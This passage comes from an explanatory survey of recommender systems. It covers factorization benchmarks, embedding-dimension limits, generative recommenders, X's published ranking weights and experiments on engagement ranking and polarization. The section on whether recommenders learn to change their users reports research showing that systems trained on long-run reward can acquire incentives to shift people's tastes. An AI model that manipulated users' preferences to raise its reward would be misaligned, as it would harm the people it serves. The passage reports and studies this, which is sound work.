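The test is coarse because 100 random items include few strong competitors. A film that a model ranks around 350th out of 3,700 has roughly an even chance of counting as a hit, though no user would scroll that far. The result is good evidence that the claimed advantage was missing on this test, but weaker evidence about which method better chooses the few items that fit on a user's screen.

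In 2021, Rendle and colleagues, now including Yehuda Koren, retested iALS on four benchmarks where other groups had reported poor results for it. Two were the tests just described. In the other two, which were harder, the program was given 80 percent of the history of users it had not trained on and had to find the remaining items in the whole catalogue. Recall@20 is roughly the share of those hidden items that appear in the top 20.

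| Benchmark | Measure | iALS, earlier reports | iALS, tuned | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 20 million ratings | Recall@20 | 0.363 | 0.395 | 0.414 |
| Million Song Dataset | Recall@20 | 0.211 | 0.309 | 0.333 |
| MovieLens, 1 million ratings | Hit rate | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| Pinterest | Hit rate | 0.876 | 0.892 | 0.890 |

The algorithm was essentially the same. The gains came from setting the penalty and the weight of unseen items by hand, and from using much longer vectors. These had 2,048 dimensions for the larger film set and 8,192 for the songs, compared with the 20 to 100 typical in 2009. Tuning mattered more than length, since even 64 dimensions on the film data beat the earlier reported results. Ohsaka and Togashi note that an influential 2018 paper used 600 dimensions for its own neural model and 200 for the factorization baseline.

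iALS did not come out on top everywhere. A neural autoencoder, which compresses a user's history into a short vector and reconstructs it, won on the larger film set. On the songs the winner was EASE, a simple linear model that learns one weight for each pair of items. Rendle and colleagues observe that most of the best scores on these two benchmarks come from a method's own inventors. That applies to their paper too, as Koren co-invented iALS, and equally patient tuning might lift its rivals.

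Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues at Netflix came to a similar view from working on a live recommender. In *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021), they reported that deep models had at first brought no significant improvement over well-tuned simple ones. When the only data were which videos each member had watched, networks of one to three layers were the most accurate. Deep models outperformed simple ones once the engineers added many different kinds of information. The clearest example was time. Offline ranking improved by more than 30 percentage points when a model was given the exact time of each past view and of the current request, instead of only categories such as day of the week.

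Some of these offline gains disappeared when Netflix tested the models on real members, and in rare cases the results got worse. Netflix had to change both its models and its offline metrics before deep learning improved its recommendations in practice.

### What a dot product cannot rank

The number of dimensions in the vectors limits which orderings a model can produce. With one dimension, every user gets either the same ranking or its reverse. With two dimensions, as a user vector turns through a full circle, two items swap places only when the vector is at right angles to the line between them. Four items form six pairs, each of which swaps at most twice per turn, so at most 12 of the 24 possible orderings can occur. Ohsaka and Togashi prove that, in general, n items in d dimensions allow at most n²ᵈ orderings, regardless of training.

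By their lower bound, suitable vectors for 20,000 items in 64 dimensions allow more than 10⁸⁹ different lists of the top 64, far more than one for every user. But the lists are still constrained, because all users share one set of item vectors. If nearly everyone prefers a group of popular items to a group of obscure ones, any item whose vector lies close enough to the popular group must also rank above the obscure ones for those users. More dimensions make it easier to keep item vectors apart.

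Ohsaka and Togashi trained iALS models with vectors of different lengths and found, as they expected, that the models with short vectors recommended mostly popular items. Some pairs of models were almost equally accurate but differed widely in how much of the catalogue they recommended, which a company choosing by accuracy alone would miss.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, approached the limit from text search, where a query vector takes the place of the user vector. They asked how many dimensions are necessary if some query must exist for every possible set of k documents out of n, with each document in the set scoring at least 2m above all the others. For vectors of length 1, the answer is at least

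d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. With a million documents and m = 0.1, sets of 10 need at least 52 dimensions and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. Real requirements are higher. When the researchers let a program adjust the vectors freely to fit all pairs among 100 documents, it needed more than 18 dimensions, where the formula gives 4.

They also built a deliberately easy test with 50,000 short texts about what people like and questions such as who likes apples, each with two correct texts. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20 percent of the correct texts within their top 100 results. Dimension only partly explains this, because a version with only 46 texts fits into 12 dimensions, and models with thousands of dimensions still failed on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 texts and 1,000 questions at once, answered every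 question correctly.

A recommender has an easier task than this, since it needs only the combinations that people want. The limit matters more if users type requests that join unrelated items with "and" or "or". The usual two-stage design partly avoids the problem, because a fast dot product retrieves candidates and a slower model without the restriction ranks them. But the second model cannot recover an item that the first stage missed.

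### Generating item codes

All these systems identify an item by an arbitrary number. In *IDs That Mean Something* (2026), Li, Salah and colleagues object that the table of vectors grows with the catalogue and that a new item's number carries no information about the item. A semantic ID replaces the number with a short sequence of codes derived from the item's content.

The usual method is residual quantization. A content model first turns the item's text, images or sound into a vector. The program finds the nearest centre point in a numbered list, records its number as the first code in the item's ID, and subtracts that point from the vector. It then does the same with the remainder and a second list, and so on. For example, if the vector is (5.2, 2.9) and the nearest centre is number 7, at (5, 3), the remainder is (0.2, −0.1). If the nearest centre in the second list is number 3, the ID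 begins 7, 3. Items with similar content tend to share their first codes, so the recommender can apply some of what it has learned about existing items to a similar new one as soon as it is added.

A generative recommender produces these codes the way a language model produces words. It takes the user's history as a sequence and computes a probability for every possible first code, then for every second code given the first. Beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial sequences at each level. Each complete sequence identifies an item. TIGER introduced this approach to recommendation in 2023. The recommender does not search through item vectors, although its output layer usually scores the codes by dot product.

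The Chinese video company Kuaishou uses the method to choose advertisements for more than 400 million users. In *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, Xiao, Sheng and colleagues (2026) explain that beam search can no longer reach an advertisement after dropping its first code, and that this code is often close to arbitrary. For 29 percent of 7.6 million advertisements, the second-nearest centre was at most about 5 percent farther away than the nearest. The new version gives each advertisement several alternative IDs, and this change alone raised revenue by 0.58 percent.

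With all its changes, the system earned 3.07 percent more than the generative system it was built on. One of the two largest single contributions, 0.58 points, came from keeping ranking as a separate final step, which reorders the finished candidates using further features of each advertisement.

Netflix has kept more of the factor-model design. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) starts from a large language model adapted to Netflix's catalogue and members through further training. Its input is text describing what a member has watched, with details such as the device and the time. Generating titles one code at a time would take too much computation, so the model condenses the text into a single vector, combines it with a learned vector for each title, and scores the whole catalogue in one pass.

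In a four-week test on about 10 percent of Netflix's traffic, GenRec beat the existing ranking model by a small but statistically significant 0.006 percent on the company's core online measure, which Netflix does not name. Offline, it improved mean reciprocal rank (MRR) by 1.6 percent. MRR is the average of scores that give a correct title 1 for first place, ½ for second, ⅓ for third, and so on. The existing model had been tuned for years and used thousands of hand-made features. GenRec used about a fortieth as many labelled examples in its final training stage, a comparison that excludes the earlier training of its language model.

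A second Netflix system works as a two-tower model, though it isn't called one. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, train a billion-parameter network on two trillion recorded events to predict what members will do next. The score is still a dot product between a user vector and a title vector. The title vector combines a learned part, as in matrix factorization, with a part computed from descriptions, human annotations and links to other titles. They sometimes hide the learned part during training so the model can score titles nobody has watched yet.

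In a one-week trial that ran alongside the live service without affecting it, this model raised mean reciprocal rank (MRR) by 7.4 to 22.5 percent on three kinds of task, and by 28.1 percent for new titles. The baseline was a 2-million-parameter version without the other improvements, so the gains cannot be attributed to size alone.

### Plain factorization in 2026

None of these companies measured its gains against plain matrix factorization, but a smaller academic study, *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, 2026), compared factorization with a recommender in which one language model writes a profile of each user from past reviews and another predicts ratings from the profile. Factorization predicted ratings more accurately, with an RMSE of 0.925 against 0.952 on Amazon film reviews and 0.786 against 0.809 on TripAdvisor. The profiles came from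 Llama 2, a model from 2023, so the result may not hold for the language models of 2026. The advantage of the profiles is that users can read and correct them, but editing a profile to favour crime stories raised predicted ratings about equally for every genre.

The same study also returns to the question that Bayesian Personalized Ranking raised in 2009. For 200 users, each method had to rank one item the user had liked among 99 the user had never reviewed. The figures give the average share of the other items that ended up below the right one, so guessing would score 0.5:

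| Method | Trained to predict | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization | which items a user chooses | 0.806 |
| Most popular items | – | 0.697 |
| Matrix factorization | ratings | 0.547 |
| Language-model profiles, with item titles | ratings | 0.542 |

This test has the same weakness as the 101-item one and includes only 200 users. Still, the gap between the two kinds of factorization is about fifty times the gap between rating-trained factorization and the language model. Mamie and van den Bergh attribute the larger gap to the training data. People mostly rate things they have already chosen, so a model trained only on ratings has no examples of things a user would pass over.

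## The dispute over optimizing for engagement, 2012 to 2026

The same user and item vectors can predict how many stars people will give a film, whether they will click on it or how long they will watch, and the company chooses which of these to predict. During the 2010s the large platforms moved from ratings toward engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies and watch time. Critics doubt that people want everything they engage with, and some argue that ranking by engagement changes people.

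### From clicks to watch time

In early 2011 YouTube's engineers were using machine learning to maximize clicks, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views rose sharply, but users often moved from one video to the next without finishing any. In 2012 the company made watch time the target instead. Views fell about 20 percent in a single day that March, according to a copy of the same account at VideoNuze.

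YouTube explained the change to video makers in a blog post. The old system had favoured videos that attracted clicks, such as those with "cleavage thumbnails". The new one favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, including whatever people watched next, and total viewing time rose at once. YouTube said that longer viewing brought more revenue and was a sign that viewers were happier with what they found. The link between viewing time and happiness was an assumption, which YouTube later qualified. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the company had changed its recommendation algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it judged partly by viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes.

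Netflix described a similar move in 2013. Amatriain wrote that the company ranked titles by how likely a member was to "play and enjoy" them. His simplest example is

score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

where a program learns the weights w₁ and w₂ from members' past choices. The predicted rating, which had been the whole object of the Netflix Prize, is now one input among several. Popularity is the other because people mostly watch what others are watching, though a ranking by popularity alone would be the same for everybody.

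### How a feed scores a post

Social media feeds also add up weighted terms, but each term is the probability of a different action. On 31 March 2023 Twitter (now X) published much of its recommendation code and, separately, the weights. For each user and post, a model estimates the probability that the user will like the post, reply to it and so on, and the program multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the results. Arvind Narayanan, one of the two researchers who had re-identified Netflix subscribers, wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute that no major platform had published such a formula before.

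Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the weights in Twitter's ranking formula as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics gives 27 for a reply, probably because Twitter revised the file containing the weights soon after releasing it. The formula does not distinguish friendly replies from hostile ones. A post with a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. A post with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 3 percent chance of a reply scores 0.43, so it ranks higher although the user is only half as likely to like it.

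X replaced this system in January 2026 with one built on the architecture of Grok, a language model from its sister company xAI. The new model learns from users' histories without the old system's hand-made features. The first releases of its code left out the weights, as Glitchwire (2026) noted in May. X added them on 13 August, as Antipov reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). JOPR's blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* goes through the code in detail. The 2023 figure for reports below is approximate and comes from the newsletter helloai.

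| Predicted action | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link | – | 20 |
| Each second spent on the post | – | 0.004 |
| Reporting the post | about −369 | −234 |

With the new weights, the two example posts score 0.10 and 0.175, so the second still ranks higher, but by a smaller margin. If the user and the author follow each other, an original post gets a reply weight of 20, and the scores become 0.25 and 0.625. The program then multiplies the scores of posts from strangers by 0.75 and reduces the scores of further posts by the same author.

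The weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like led to the claim that one report cancels 468 likes. JOPR points out that this is wrong because the weights multiply the probabilities that a particular viewer will take each action, not counts of what others have done. A 0.1 percent chance that this viewer will report the post subtracts 0.234 from its score. The weights also account for how common each action is, since the probabilities of rare actions such as reports and replies would hardly affect the score without a large multiplier. A weight therefore does not directly measure how much X values an action.

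The model estimates what a user will do, and X chooses how much weight the formula gives each action. X could change the order of every feed by editing these weights, without retraining the model. But publishing them does not fully explain the ranking. Leibniz HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* argues that any political slant is now in the trained model, because populist and right-wing posts draw quick reactions and the model has learned to predict them.

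### Training on choices the system shaped

A live recommender gets most of its training data from people choosing among items that it showed them. If it never shows someone a film, that person will probably not watch it, and a method such as iALS treats the missing view as evidence that the person does not like the film.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). *T-RECS* (2021), which tried to replicate the work, describes the design. Each simulated user has a true utility for every item but knows it only imperfectly. At each step, the user picks one item from a recommended list, favoring those near the top. Some recommenders train once, while others retrain repeatedly on users' choices from their lists. For comparison, an ideal recommender has access to everyone's true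 preferences.

The simulated users ended up behaving more alike than they did under the ideal recommender. The researchers compared each user with the user whose preferences were most similar and calculated their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of items both chose divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If two people have each watched ten films and share five, their similarity is 5/15, or 0.33.

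This result depends on how one finds that most similar user. *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) points out that Chaney and colleagues did so using the recommender's estimate of preferences, which changes with each retraining. With a different definition of homogenization, in largely the same simulated world, not every recommender made users more alike than the ideal one did. The loop exists, but the simulation does not show that it generally makes people's choices more uniform.

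D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, tested a feedback loop with human participants. They first showed 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten news articles about the same event, with political labels ranging from left to right. Each step up the list raised an article's chance of a click by about 9 percent, a mild effect. People preferred articles from their own side. After clicking, about half of those with strong views said they would like or share the article, compared with 30 to 40 percent of moderates and centrists.

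Another 1,534 people then used lists that changed with each click. In the neutral version, every click counted equally and everyone saw the same list. In the second version, a like or share added 100 times as much popularity as a click, and the left, centre and right each had a separate list. Left- and right-leaning participants using the second version clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 percent more often, mostly in place of centrist news. Polarization rose on three of the four topics, but not on gender policies.

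The experiment changed two things at once, so it cannot separate the effect of rewarding engagement from the effect of personalizing the lists. In the researchers' simulations, both had an effect, and personalization had the larger one. A weight of 100 is also extreme, and there were only three independent lists per topic and version. The mechanism is still clear. If people with strong views press the buttons more often, a system that counts button presses gives them more influence over what others see. This does not require a sophisticated model, since the ranking here was a running count.

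### What people engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with its users' opinions. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from. The differences below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

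| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

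Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Yet people liked its choices only slightly better overall, and liked its political choices less, which is hard to explain if engagement simply reveals what people want. Readers also reported feeling a little happier (+0.12), so the algorithm's effect on their mood was not entirely negative.

Milli and colleagues then reranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new lists were less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Ranking by stated preferences could therefore reinforce people's existing opinions. However, the pool of tweets was small, and the engagement algorithm had picked half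 of it. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if there were any in the pool. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without giving people more tweets from their own side.

A later study of 715 X users, led by Ziv Epstein, measured users' broader values instead of their opinions about single posts. The users answered a questionnaire covering 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and the researchers scored the posts in the users' feeds on the same scale. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. People often reply to posts that annoy them, and the ranking counts those replies as interest.

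One possible remedy is to let users choose how much each value counts in ranking their feeds. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a program that ranked posts by the values expressed in them, using weights the users set. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users built feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from the engagement-ranked ones. Epstein warns that such a tool might do little more than echo a person's tastes.

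### Experiments on live feeds

These comparisons measure a feed's content and people's immediate reactions to it, but not whether it changes their attitudes. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual feeds to chronological ones. According to IDDP's *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), these users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms. The researchers found no significant change in political attitudes or affective polarization (hostility toward the opposing party).

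Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation for this null result in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to keep it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the users had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment could test switching the algorithm on as well as off.

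Switching off X's algorithmic feed had no significant effect on political attitudes, but switching it on made people use X more and moved some of their opinions to the right. Among the roughly 1,200 people who started on the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithmic one were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration and crime. Neither switch changed party loyalty or affective polarization.

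The people who switched the algorithm on also started following more conservative activists, whose accounts would have stayed in their feeds even if they had later switched it off. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, turning it off for a few months in 2020 might have come too late to reverse the effect. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may simply respond differently from people who had kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, though they could not rule out differences in personality.

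Their experiment tests X's whole algorithm under a particular owner, so it does not isolate the effect of optimizing for engagement. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm chose posts with far more likes and comments and showed more conservative posts. The data do not show whether it showed more conservative posts because it chose posts with more engagement.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, kept X's algorithm but changed how much polarizing political content people saw. Their browser extension used a language model to check each post for eight attitudes, such as partisan hostility and support for undemocratic practices. A political post with at least four of them counted as polarizing. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts far down some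 people's feeds and added more of them to others'. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

Participants who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party on a 100-degree scale, and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both estimates are imprecise; the first ranges from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People also felt less angry and sad while reading the feed with fewer of these posts, but this effect had disappeared by the final survey.

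The result shows that a feed's content can affect polarization, an effect the other two experiments did not detect. It is weaker evidence against engagement ranking, because polarizing political posts drew no more engagement than other political posts, although political posts overall drew more than nonpolitical ones. The experiment also does not establish what a company would lose by demoting polarizing posts. People marked 4.15 percent of posts as favourites in the feed with those posts demoted and 4.96 percent in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant but might matter to a business.

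### Do recommenders learn to change their users?

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks learns to change people's preferences as well as find them. It makes people more predictable, because predictable people can be shown things they will click on. He suggested that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm pushes users toward extremes.

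Whether a recommender has an incentive to change its users' tastes depends on how its engineers train it. The factor model of 2009 only fits past ratings. It doesn't represent how watching *Titanic* might change Joe's taste, so training cannot favour a recommendation for its effect on him. The same is true of a network that predicts the next click from a fixed record of past clicks. Such a system may still change people, as the running count in D'Ignazi and colleagues' experiment did, but only as a side effect.

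Unlike a model that maximizes the next click, a system trained on long-run reward can learn to change users' tastes. Suppose video A has a 10 percent chance of a click and leaves the user's tastes alone. Video B has only an 8 percent chance, but being shown it changes the user's tastes so that every later recommendation has a 14 percent chance. A model that maximizes the next click recommends A. Over ten visits, A's strategy averages 10 × 0.10 = 1 click, while B's averages 0.08 + 9 × 0.14 = 1.34. A system that learns from the ten-visit total will therefore learn to recommend B, even if the new taste is for conspiracy theories.

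*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that designers can accidentally give a learning system an incentive to change its future data through its own outputs. In the paper's simplest test, a program repeatedly chooses between an action that gives more reward now but lowers the next reward and one that gives less now but raises the next. A program that learns only from immediate reward should choose the first. The researchers then added an outer loop that ran several such programs side by side and periodically copied the ones with the best results. This could lead the programs to sacrifice immediate reward for later gains, although none of them was individually trained to do so. In a toy model of content recommendation, the outer loop likewise improved its results by changing the simulated users.

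Companies also optimize outside the model's training when they test several versions of a recommender and keep the one people use longest. YouTube's 2012 target already included the videos people would watch after the next one. Russell's argument therefore applies better to the whole platform, including its engineers and experiments, than to the model that predicts clicks.

The evidence for Russell's claim is still thin. Gauthier and colleagues found that a feed can have lasting effects on whom people follow, a change that a system with a long-run objective could exploit, but they did not test whether X's system had learned to cause it. Russell's premise about predictability is also doubtful. In D'Ignazi and colleagues' first experiment, centrists were the most likely to click on articles matching their own position, at about twice the rate expected by chance, compared with about one and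 a half times for people with extreme views. People with extreme views stood out instead for how often they liked and shared articles.

### Courts and regulators

The dispute reached the courts in 2026, when a Los Angeles jury returned a verdict against Meta and YouTube in a case about harm to a young user. Settlements followed, and in November the European Commission issued findings on TikTok. The companies' main defence concerns causation, and the feed experiments do little to settle it because they mostly measured political attitudes and passing emotions in adults. Gauthier and colleagues asked about wellbeing and found no significant change, but their participants were about 50 years old on average, and switching to a chronological feed differs from giving up the platform.
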